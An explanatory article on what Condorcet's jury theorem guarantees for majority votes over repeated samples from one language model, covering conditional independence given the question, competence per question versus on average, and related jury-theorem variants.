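# What jury theorems guarantee for majority votes over samples from one language model

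## Condorcet's theorem and the vote over a model's samples

A jury theorem relates the probability that a group decides correctly by voting to the number of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest one in 1785. He showed that if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, then the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Political theorists have used this result to defend democracy, and have argued over it. More recently, engineers have applied it to large language models. They ask one model the same question many times, treat each answer as one juror's vote, and take the most frequent answer.

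### Drawing samples and counting them

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked, with higher values making them more common. Some systems draw only from the most likely tokens, such as the top 40. Always picking the single most likely token is called greedy decoding, and asking again then gives the same or nearly the same answer.

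Repeated sampling changes only the random draws. The weights, settings and prompt stay the same. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that the network uses to compute its probabilities, and the prompt is the whole text that the model receives. Each complete answer produced in this way is a *sample*, and *n* is the number of samples. Because an early token affects all later ones, two samples can diverge after a few words and reach different answers.

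A short program then extracts the final answer from each sample and discards the rest. If one sample reaches 18 by multiplying and another by adding, the program counts two votes for 18. An answer wins a *majority vote* if more than half of the samples give it, and a *plurality vote* if it is the most common answer, even though its share may be far below half. Most of the literature on language models uses "majority vote" for both. The two coincide when there are two possible answers and *n* is odd, which is the case Condorcet's theorem covers.

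Majority voting over a language model's samples goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google, who named it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Their prompts contained a few worked examples, which led the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is". They drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. Greedy decoding is not a random sample, so the 17.9-point difference does not exactly measure the gain of forty voters over one.

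They also tried giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned a higher probability. The best such weighting, which adjusted for length, scored 74.1%, practically the same as an unweighted vote, because the adjusted probabilities of the samples were close to each other. They conjectured that the vote works because there are many ways to reason wrongly, and wrong paths are less likely than right ones to reach the same final answer. This argument differs from Condorcet's and concerns questions with many possible answers.

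Developers now use the vote both to choose the answer a system returns and to replace missing correct labels. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named the second use test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. The software draws samples on an unlabeled question (64 in their main experiments), treats the most frequent answer as correct, and trains the model by rewarding the samples that agree with it.

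In this kind of training, it matters a good deal what the vote can guarantee, because the model learns from any wrong answer the vote picks. Zuo and colleagues reported large gains. Without any correct labels, a small open model went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which surveys the field, says that when training without labels works "remains unsettled". It lists cases where such training collapsed or lost a correct answer because the consensus was wrong.

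### The theorem of 1785

Condorcet's theorem was largely forgotten after his death until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. Condorcet's own text does not follow modern mathematics, and later authors wrote the modern wording. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. An odd number *n* of voters each choose one, and the majority decides. The theorem has two premises.

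- Independence: learning that some voters are right tells one nothing about whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.

These assumptions imply that the majority's probability of being right rises with each added pair of voters and tends to 1 as *n* grows without bound.

Both premises are strong, and later authors have replaced each with something weaker. With the premises as they stand, though, one can compute the majority's accuracy exactly. Write M(*n*, *p*) for it. The chance that a particular set of *k* voters is right and the remaining *n* − *k* are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because independence allows one to multiply. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways of choosing the *k* voters, and the majority is right whenever *k* is at least (*n* + 1)/2. Hence

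M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Suppose three voters each have *p* = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly higher than one voter's 0.6. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups, and for voters who are right only 40% of the time.

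| Voters (n) | Majority accuracy, p = 0.6 | Majority accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

The two columns add up to 1 in every row. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that exchanging *p* and 1 − *p* only swaps the labels "right" and "wrong", so M(*n*, 1 − *p*) = 1 − M(*n*, *p*). The majority vote of 101 independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.4, is right on about one question in fifty. The voters are independent in both columns. Only the competence premise fails in the right-hand column, so voting lowers accuracy there by as much as it raises it in the left-hand column.

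Why does the accuracy rise with each pair? Suppose *n* = 2*m* + 1 voters have voted and two more arrive. They can change the outcome in two situations only. Either the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, or it was ahead by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful change from that of the helpful one leaves

M(n + 2, p) − M(n, p) = C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

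Every factor in this formula is positive except possibly the last, which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. With *n* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, the formula gives 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, the increase in accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648. When *p* is exactly one half, the step is zero and a majority vote of any size is right half the time. If a coin toss settles ties, accuracy is the same for each odd number of voters and the even number after it, as Sasahara and colleagues note, so a vote of 40 samples is exactly as accurate as a vote of 39.

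The law of large numbers gives an easier proof that the majority's accuracy goes to 1 when *p* is above one half. If voters are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the share of correct votes lies farther than a given distance from *p* goes to zero as the number of voters grows, however small that distance is. A wrong majority means that the share of correct votes is below one half, and so farther than *p* − ½ from *p*. The probability of a wrong majority therefore goes to zero. When *p* is below one half, the same steps show that the probability of a *correct* majority goes to zero.

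The proof does not give the number of voters needed. Under a standard bound, the probability that the vote misses the answer a single voter is more likely to give is at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this bound to samples from a language model in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. At *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 101, the bound is 0.13 and the true probability is 0.021, so the bound is valid but loose. The exponent depends on the square of the distance between *p* and one half, so convergence is quick for fairly good voters but very slow when *p* is barely above one half. At *p* = 0.51, a majority needs roughly 6,800 voters to be right 95% of the time.

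### From jurors to samples

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook on the subject, applies the theorem to language models in the usual way. It states that if a model has a probability above 0.5 of producing a correct chain of reasoning, then by the law of large numbers the accuracy of a majority vote over independent samples approaches 100%. But this doesn't specify what the probability is measured on. A model does not have one accuracy, and two different quantities could serve as *p*.

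For a fixed model, prompt and settings, *θ* is the probability that one sample answers a particular question correctly, or roughly the fraction of correct answers in a very large number of samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues use this quantity, under another symbol, and point out that when there are two possible answers and *θ* is below one half, drawing more samples makes the majority verdict more stable without making it correct.

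The other quantity, *s*, is the average of *θ* over a set of questions. The usual benchmark score, which is the percentage correct with one sample per question, estimates *s*. People tend to have this score at hand when they use Condorcet's formula.

Putting a model's average accuracy into Condorcet's formula gives poor predictions. StrategyQA is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, so it fits the theorem's two-answer setting. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM scored 75.3% on it with greedy decoding and 81.6% with a vote over 40 samples. Forty independent voters, each with an accuracy of 0.753, would give a correct majority more than 99.9% of the time. The paper doesn't report the average accuracy of a single sample, which was perhaps lower than the greedy score, but even voters with an accuracy of 0.65 would have reached about 97%.

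*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes software that classifies the speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The software combines three classifiers by majority vote, and the paper cites Condorcet's theorem as the motivation and gives the binomial formula. The classifiers use the same underlying model but receive different examples and audio excerpts with the question, so they are not samples in the strict sense used here. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and the vote reached 87.7%. If the three had been independent, the vote would have reached 94.3%. The paper acknowledges that they are not independent and calls the result consistent with the theorem "under weak positive correlation". The correlation seems stronger than that, because the vote gained only one point over the best classifier, while independence would have brought a gain of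 more than seven.

In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), neither majority voting nor any of four more elaborate rules consistently beat a single sample. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, who cited Condorcet for the majority rule, drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models at moderate to high temperatures. The questions had two possible answers each and covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events later than the models' training data. On the small set of expert questions, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This resembles the right-hand column of the table, but with much lower accuracy.

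They argue that the errors of language models are strongly correlated, so the independence premise fails. Sasahara and colleagues, writing in the same year, seem to hold the opposite: when samples on one item come from a fixed model with the same prompt and settings, the votes are independent and the binomial formula holds exactly. Both claims can be true if one group means independence for a fixed question and the other means independence across many questions. "Accuracy" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may mean *θ* or *s*. Condorcet did not need to settle this because his jurors were different people. When one model casts every vote, one must specify what the voter is, which accuracy has to exceed one half, and what must be held fixed for the votes to count as independent.

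## Independence: with the question fixed, and across questions

Votes can be independent in two senses. They are probabilistically independent, as Condorcet assumed, when knowing some votes gives no information about the others. They are causally independent when no vote influences another. A secret ballot provides only causal independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems calls it a tempting mistake to infer one kind from the other.

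### Jurors who hear the same witness

Suppose jurors vote secretly and never speak to each other, but all hear the same witness. The witness tells the truth in 80% of trials and lies in the rest. Each juror reaches the right verdict with probability 0.9 after truthful testimony and 0.2 after a lie. Over all trials, a juror is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the votes were independent, two jurors would both be right in 0.76² = 0.578 of trials, but they are both right in 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656 of them.

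Learning that one juror was right should raise the probability that another was right from 0.76 to 0.86, because it suggests that the witness was truthful. Learning that the first juror was wrong should lower it to 0.43. But for someone who already knows that the witness was truthful, the probability that the second juror was right is 0.9 whether or not the first was.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a general principle of this in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. If two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, he held, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once one fixes whether that cause occurred. In symbols, with C for the common cause,

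P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

and the same holds when C is absent. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds that the principle runs from a correlation to the existence of a common cause, and doesn't show that the cause was at work on a particular occasion. Two wrong jurors make it 94% likely in this example that the witness lied, but they could both have misjudged an honest one.

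When votes have several common causes, one has to fix all of them to make the votes independent. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in the defendant on sunny days. Even if one knows that the defendant is innocent, a vote to acquit is evidence of good weather, and so of more votes to acquit. This is a problem for the usual modern statement of Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independence after fixing only the right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann propose fixing the right answer and every common cause of the votes, together called the decision problem.

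They also prove conditions under which the votes are independent given the decision problem: no vote influences another, and the right answer does not itself depend on things that separately drive different votes. Their example shows why the second condition is needed. Two agents each watch one suspect, and the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. If we know that no meeting took place and learn that one agent expected it, we can infer that his suspect went out, so the other suspect stayed in and the other agent did not expect a meeting. Fixing the right answer therefore makes opinions dependent that were independent before.

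### Two samples of the same answer distribution

The samples of a language model meet both conditions as long as the software starts each one afresh. The common causes of the votes are the prompt, the weights and the settings. Call them *q*, *w* and *c*, and let *uᵢ* stand for the random numbers that the software uses to pick the tokens of sample *i*. The answer is then a function of these four things:

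answerᵢ = f(q, w, c, uᵢ).

The second sample starts again from the prompt, without the first sample's text in its input. With *q*, *w* and *c* fixed, the two answers can differ only because of *u₁* and *u₂*, and since these random numbers are independent, so are the answers. The random numbers also have no effect on which answer is right, so the case of the two agents cannot arise. Each sample is therefore right with the same probability *θ* whatever the other samples contain, which is what "independent by construction" means.

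Votes on a fixed question can be independent even though they all come from one network trained on one body of data, because a shared cause produces a correlation only if it varies. A bent coin has the same bend on every toss, and its tosses are independent. If it lands heads 80% of the time, most tosses will agree, but that doesn't mean one toss affects another. In the same way, a model that gives the same wrong answer in 95 samples out of 100 has a low *θ* on that question, but its samples are still independent draws.

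Fixing the question fixes *θ*, but *θ* may still be unknown, since nobody can read it off the weights. A person who doesn't know *θ* and sees one correct sample rightly becomes more confident that the next will be correct, because the first is evidence about *θ*. The votes are therefore dependent for that person, even though they are independent given *θ*. Anyone who estimates *θ* by drawing many samples relies on both facts.

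### The same votes when the question varies

Now suppose we draw a question at random from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, half easy for the model (*θ* = 0.9) and half hard (*θ* = 0.3), and take two samples without knowing which kind it is. The average accuracy *s* is 0.6. Both samples are right with probability ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.45, while independence would give 0.36. If the first sample is right, the question is easy with probability 0.75, and the second sample is right with probability 0.75 too. If the first is wrong, the second is right with probability only 0.375.

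The same samples can be independent with the question fixed and correlated across questions. An observer who knows the question learns nothing more about the second vote from the first. Fixing only the right answer does not make the votes independent. Questions whose answer is "yes" usually include easy and hard ones, so two votes on a question known only to have that answer remain correlated.

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gives the general form. It concerns *exchangeable* votes, meaning votes whose joint probabilities stay the same when one reorders the voters. Samples are exchangeable, since it makes no difference which one the software drew first. De Finetti showed that any unending sequence of exchangeable right-or-wrong votes behaves as if chance first drew a number *θ* from some distribution G, and then tossed a coin with probability *θ* of landing "right"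 for each vote, independently. The probability of a particular sequence of *n* votes, *k* of them right, is therefore

P(sequence) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dG(θ).

For the benchmark just described, G has half its weight at 0.9 and half at 0.3, so the integral is ½ × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ½ × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If G has all its weight at one value, the formula reduces to the independent case that Condorcet assumed.

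It must be possible to extend the sequence indefinitely. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one "right" ball and one "wrong" ball are exchangeable, but they always disagree, and no hidden *θ* can produce that. Language models meet the condition because we can always draw another sample. Such votes are therefore never negatively correlated. A common *θ* can make samples err together, but it cannot make one sample more likely to be right when another is wrong.

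De Finetti's theorem does not identify what *θ* varies over. In an application to language models, *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes G both as the spread of success rates across problems and as a distribution from which each fresh session draws a success rate for the problem, so that a good session "lands in a strong reasoning basin". If *θ* varies only between questions, the votes on any one question are independent. But if it varies between sessions, the votes are dependent even with the question fixed, and a whole session can go wrong on a question that the model usually gets right.

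### Five sessions with one small model

Bay and Yearick tested whether sessions differ in this way, using a public log by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush. The log contains five sessions, each with 256 samples from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The prompt and settings stayed the same, with a temperature of 0.8. For each problem, one can compare the share of correct answers across the five sessions. These shares would differ somewhat even if the draws were independent and *θ* were constant. Any variation beyond that means that *θ* changed between sessions, or that samples within a session were dependent in some other way.

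The results showed almost no variation between sessions beyond what chance would produce. The estimated correlation between two votes on the same problem in the same session was 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. On a problem with *θ* = 0.5, a correct first sample would then raise the probability that the second is correct from 50% to 50.035%. The same correlation would arise if *θ* varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone gives the share of correct answers among 256 samples a standard deviation of about 3.1 points.

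*When More Sampling Hurts* treats the result as near zero and concludes that a new session does not move the success rate beyond sampling noise. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the interval does not include zero. Either a very small dependence exists or the correction for chance variation is slightly off. This hardly matters for voting, because a shift of one or two points can change the limit of a vote between two answers only if *θ* is within one or two points of one half.

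In the same log, however, two votes on a problem drawn at random from the 500 have a correlation of 0.40. The model's average accuracy was about 27%, so the probability that the next sample is correct rises to about 56% after one correct sample and drops to about 16% after one wrong sample. Nearly all of this correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems.

This measurement covers one small model, one benchmark and one setting, and it seems to be the only one of its kind. Zero correlation follows from the way samples are drawn, so the experiment tested the software more than the theory. It would have revealed a fault such as random numbers shared between samples, but it doesn't show that every commercial service keeps the weights and the prompt fixed from day to day.

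### Cases that strain the definition

At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer every time, or nearly so. If the answers are identical, *θ* is either 0 or 1 for each question, so learning the first vote cannot change the probability that the next is correct. The votes are therefore independent given the question, but the extra ones are useless. Across questions, their correlation is 1, or undefined if the model is always right or always wrong. Conditional independence thus does not imply that the answers are diverse. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied by changing *θ*, but it does not make them more independent given the question, because they already are at any temperature.

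Sessions may differ in ways that the user cannot see. For example, a service might run two versions of a model, one with *θ* = 0.8 on a certain yes-or-no question and one with *θ* = 0.4. If the service picks a version at random for each session, with equal probability, a large majority vote is right in about half of the sessions. If it instead picks a version at random for each sample, every sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and a large majority vote is almost certainly right. The average accuracy is 0.6 in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the version is drawn once per session or separately for each sample.

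Random numbers can be a hidden common cause too. If the software uses the same ones for two samples, the second is a copy of the first, even with the prompt, weights and settings fixed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright used a similar case against Reichenbach, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A factory's process yields a chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Starting the process causes both, but they remain correlated even given that the process has started. With a language model, counting the random numbers among the common causes removes the correlation, because they fully determine both samples. The two samples still provide only one vote's worth of information.

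Some systems write the beginning of an answer once and let the model finish it many times. Bay and Yearick note that attempts with a long common beginning are more alike than attempts that diverge early. The finished answers are independent given that beginning, which acts as part of the prompt, but not given the question alone, because they share the randomness in the beginning. They are therefore not samples in the sense used here. Neither are answers that a model gives one after another in a single conversation. Each new answer has the earlier ones in its input, so even causal independence fails, as it does for jurors who deliberate.

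### What "correlated errors" refers to

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors for the poor results of their votes, while Bay and Yearick find almost no correlation within a question. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each study let vary.

| Measurement | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick: two samples of one model, same problem | the session | 0.0007 |
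| Bay and Yearick: two samples of one model, random problem | the problem | 0.40 |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues: answers of different models | the question | positive |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues: different models choosing A, B, C or D after a random string | the string | up to 0.35 |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues computed their correlations over questions or over prompts. The random strings were a control. No answer to them is correct, so shared knowledge of facts cannot be the only reason models agree. The models' choices are correlated across strings because some strings draw several models towards the same letter. With one string fixed, the separately drawn choices of two models are independent.

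They measured agreement among the samples with Fleiss' κ, which compares how often samples agree with how often they would agree by chance, given the overall frequency of each answer. A high κ does not show that samples are dependent within a question. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. Two independent samples agree 82% of the time, whereas the overall frequencies predict 50%, so κ is 0.64.

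They also measured how concentrated the wrong answers were, using 200 samples on each of 128 MATH problems. When the most frequent answer was wrong, it made up 65–87% of all wrong answers. This concentration reflects the probabilities of the answers on a question, and independent draws from a lopsided distribution would show it too. They call errors correlated if voters who are wrong tend to choose the same wrong option. This definition does not apply to the two-option questions in their voting experiments, which have only one wrong option.

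Their heading "Temperature sampling does not induce independence" rests on the finding that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of model-question pairs. This shows that a model's preferred answer is stable, and it suggests that raising the temperature won't correct a wrong majority vote, but it isn't evidence about independence.

Bay and Yearick are also somewhat inconsistent. They write that "genuine correlation" limits voting when the voters are distinct models, and cite Kohli's measurement of an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models used as judges. If that correlation is over the items judged, as is usual for such panels, it is the same kind of number as their own 0.40 for one model, which they attribute to difficulty. Nine models that judge one fixed item separately are also independent given the item, but unlike nine samples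 of one model, each has its own probability of being right.

So the two papers largely describe the same fact, that samples on a question are independent draws and questions differ in how likely a draw is to be right. Both also predict that when the model favours a wrong answer to a question, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

Correlated errors don't fully explain why voting fails, though. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always right on half of them and right 60% of the time on the rest has votes with a correlation of 0.25 across questions, yet a large vote will be right on every question. A model with *θ* = 0.4 on every question has uncorrelated votes, but a large vote will always be wrong.

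The wording also affects which remedies look sensible, because calling the errors correlated can suggest that the draws need better randomness. With the question fixed, the draws are already independent, and the limit of the vote can change only if the probabilities of the answers change. The remedies that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest, such as giving the model retrieved documents or tools, or training models on separate data, all work by changing these probabilities. Any benefit from a higher temperature would come the same way. Bay and Yearick recommend spreading out the answers through temperature or varied prompts, but they have only planned a test of whether this makes the vote more accurate.

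## Competence: on average, on each question, and among many answers

A model's samples on a fixed question are independent draws, so the limit of a large vote depends on Condorcet's other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. For a language model, this can mean being right more than half the time over a set of questions (*s* > 1/2) or on one particular question (*θ* > 1/2). A benchmark score is evidence only that *s* > 1/2.

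### Right on average and wrong in the limit

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives the example of a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and adopts the majority view. The economists may well do better than chance on economic questions in general. But very few foresaw that the banking crisis would lead to a major recession, because their data were misleading and some of their shared assumptions were wrong. A larger panel would have been more likely to give the wrong answer on that question.

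They illustrate the problem with an invented case. Each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy half of the questions and 0.49 on the difficult half, so a single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority vote of a very large group is nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about half the time. It takes about 6,800 voters for the majority to be wrong 95% of the time on the difficult questions.

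Majority voting can make up for differences in accuracy between jurors, but not between questions. Suppose that, on one question, two thirds of the jurors have an accuracy of 0.7 and the rest an accuracy of 0.3. The average is about 0.57, and the majority of a large jury will almost certainly be right, because the strong and weak jurors vote on the same question. When accuracy differs between questions, every juror faces the same hard question, and their higher accuracy on other questions doesn't help.

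A further difficulty for human groups is that new members can be less able than existing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. Samples from one model cannot differ in this way, because they all have the same *θ*.

### Why the two premises rarely hold together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, examines an argument for Condorcet's two premises, competence and independence, that switches between two notions of probability. The argument for competence draws a case at random from a large class. Judges sometimes err because the evidence is misleading, but such cases are exceptions, so over all criminal cases a judge is right more often than wrong. The argument for independence holds one case fixed. Judges who vote secretly after hearing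 the same evidence and discussion have nothing left that could connect their votes, so the votes are independent. Each argument is sound under its own notion of probability, but Dietrich's point is that the theorem needs both premises to hold under the same one.

When the decision problem is held fixed, along with all the common causes of the votes, independence is a safe assumption. Competence then means that voters are more likely than not to be right on that particular problem, which an observer can hardly ever know. For example, an innocent defendant might falsely confess in court to protect the real murderer. An observer who sees strong evidence of guilt can predict that nearly every judge will convict, but can infer only that the judges' accuracy is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if he is innocent. To find out which, the observer would have to know the answer that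 the vote was supposed to supply.

If we instead draw the problem at random, competence becomes credible. It still depends on the class of problems, because anyone does badly on a class that includes only the problems they get wrong. But for a natural class, such as all criminal trials, Dietrich expects most voters to be right more than half of the time. He adds that the opposite would be unstable, because people who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse all their judgments. However, independence fails here, as it did for the jurors who all heard the same witness.

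The theorem is in more trouble when the problem is drawn at random, because its independence premise is then known to be false. With the problem fixed, the competence premise may be true, though nobody can confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general dilemma in which independence is plausible only if one holds many facts fixed, and competence only if one holds few. The premises don't logically contradict each other. Both would hold if voters were more likely right than wrong on every problem, but realistic sets of problems nearly always include some misleading ones.

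### What the dilemma leaves open for samples

The table applies Dietrich's argument to samples of one model on yes-or-no questions, with the weights and settings fixed throughout.

| What else is held fixed | Are the samples independent? | What competence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the question is random | No, if *θ* varies between questions | *s* above one half |
| Only the correct answer, "yes" or "no" | Usually not | An average *θ* above one half on the "yes" questions and also on the "no" questions |
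| The question, in its exact wording | Yes, exactly | *θ* above one half on this question |

Even the last row is only an approximation for human jurors, because nobody can list all the common causes of their votes. The only common causes of a model's samples are the prompt, the weights and the settings, so any remaining doubt about the theorem is about *θ*.

Drawing more samples does not remove this doubt. If 95 of 100 samples answer "yes", then *θ* is about 0.95 if "yes" is correct and about 0.05 if it is not. Another thousand samples would make both estimates more precise but would not help anyone choose between them. Dietrich's observer in the courtroom is in the same position.

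Reversing the verdicts does not help either, unless someone already has the correct answers. On the small set of expert questions where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured an accuracy of 5.7%, giving the opposite answer every time would have scored about 94%, but the same rule would make most answers wrong on a set where the model is usually right. The model also cannot learn from its record and correct itself, as Dietrich's voter might, because its weights do not change between samples.

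It is easy to confuse average accuracy with accuracy on a single question, even in formal work. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) defines a problem-solver's reliability as its rate of correct answers over a distribution of problems. Its law for majority votes, however, concerns a single decision, on which each sample is right with probability *p*. The law gives the familiar result that a vote can reach any desired reliability if *p* is above one half. This is true if *p* is *θ*. If *p* is instead the average over problems, the result follows only if the attempts are also independent across problems. Aksu does assume independent attempts in that part of the paper. He says that a later section drops this assumption and finds that errors with a shared cause can keep the vote's error rate from falling below a certain level.

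### Whether one voter has an accuracy on one question

One might object that *θ* makes no sense for a human juror, who decides a case once and is either right or wrong. To say that the juror had a 70% chance of being right, we have to say what could have gone differently.

Dietrich answers that the juror's private circumstances could have been different, such as how well he slept or whether he was listening when the witness spoke. But Dietrich would keep the juror's schooling fixed, even though it also affects only that juror's vote, because he thinks it would be weird to imagine a random experiment that picks a new education for the juror while keeping the temperature of the courtroom the same. The juror's accuracy therefore depends on someone's choice of which circumstances stay fixed and which vary.

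A second difficulty is that, if all the evidence is public, only irrelevant factors such as lack of sleep can make a juror's vote vary. A perfectly rational juror would ignore those and vote the same way every time, so his accuracy on the case would be either 0 or 1. Dietrich admits that this makes the fixed-problem version of the theorem less attractive, because the votes may have hardly any randomness for the law of large numbers to apply to.

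Both difficulties are much smaller for a language model. The sampling software has already drawn the line: the random numbers vary, and everything else stays the same. The model gives every possible complete answer *y* a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

θ = Σ P(y), summed over all complete answers y whose final answer is correct.

There are far too many such answers to add up their probabilities one by one, but anyone with access to the model and the correct answer can estimate the sum by sampling. With 400 samples, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. For a juror, such repetitions are only hypothetical.

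Part of the objection remains, because *θ* depends on the prompt and its settings, and rewording the question can change it. To define the model's accuracy on a question across phrasings, one has to choose a collection of phrasings, and this choice is as open as the choice of Dietrich's class of trials. At temperature zero, the model also resembles the perfectly rational juror, in that *θ* is well defined but voting doesn't help.

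### Competence on every question

The conditional jury theorem takes account of what one holds fixed. Write *x* for some set of facts that can vary from one decision to the next. The theorem has two premises:

- Conditional independence: given any value of *x*, the voters' being right or wrong are independent events.
- Conditional competence: given any value of *x*, every voter is right with the same probability, and this probability is above one half.

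It follows, as in Condorcet's theorem, that a larger odd group is more likely to be right and that its probability of being right tends to 1 as the group grows. We can choose *x* freely. The theorem reduces to Condorcet's if *x* has only one possible value, and becomes the version that most of the literature uses if *x* is the correct answer.

For samples, *x* should be the question, since that makes the first premise true. The second premise then requires *θ* to be above one half on every question in the set, which is much stricter than requiring the average, *s*, to be above one half. A single question with a popular wrong answer is enough to break the premise, even when *s* is above one half.

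Competence can fail even when *x* is only the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "the problem of incredible truths". A panel of climate experts may easily recognize that temperatures will rise, but would find it hard to recognize that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is true. Something similar can happen when a model judges whether a proposed numerical solution is correct. Suppose one proposal in ten is correct, and the model accepts correct proposals 20% of the time and rejects wrong ones 95% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.875. If *θ* is the same for all proposals of each kind, a large vote will reject every proposal, including the correct ones. It will then be right on 90% of the questions, slightly more than a single sample.

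### A tendency to competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace conditional competence with a weaker premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "tendency to competence". Voters may be worse than a coin toss on some questions, but *θ* must be above one half by exactly a given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. For example, *θ* must equal 0.6 on at least as many questions as it equals 0.4, and 0.8 on at least as many as 0.2.

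They illustrate this with a distribution that has six values.

| θ above one half | Share of questions | Mirror value below one half | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.0 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 0.4 | 20% |

In every row the second column is at least as large as the fourth, so the condition holds. The average accuracy *s* is 0.57.

The competence-sensitive jury theorem combines this premise with conditional independence. Under these assumptions, larger odd-sized groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy tends to a limit below 1 unless voters are competent on practically every question.

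The proof of the first conclusion works by pairing questions. Majorities at 0.4 and 0.6 mirror each other, so if one matches each question at 0.4 with a question at 0.6, the two together contribute an average of one half, however many people vote. In the example, the 20% of questions at 0.4 cancel 20 of the 35 points at 0.6, and 15 points remain. In the same way 10 points remain at 0.8 and 5 points at 1.0. The matched questions make up 70% of the set and contribute 0.35 to the accuracy. The total for *n* voters is therefore

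0.35 + 0.05 + 0.10 × M(n, 0.8) + 0.15 × M(n, 0.6),

where M is the majority's accuracy from Condorcet's formula. With one voter this is 0.57. Both M terms rise towards 1 as *n* grows, so the total rises towards 0.65. The condition guarantees that the leftover shares are never negative, and so no term can pull the total down.

Questions with *θ* equal to 0 or 1 contribute the same amount to the majority's average accuracy whatever the number of voters, so Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the condition need not cover them. Language models are always wrong on some questions. A model that never solves 30% of a benchmark can still gain accuracy from every added pair of samples, provided that its accuracy on the rest meets the condition.

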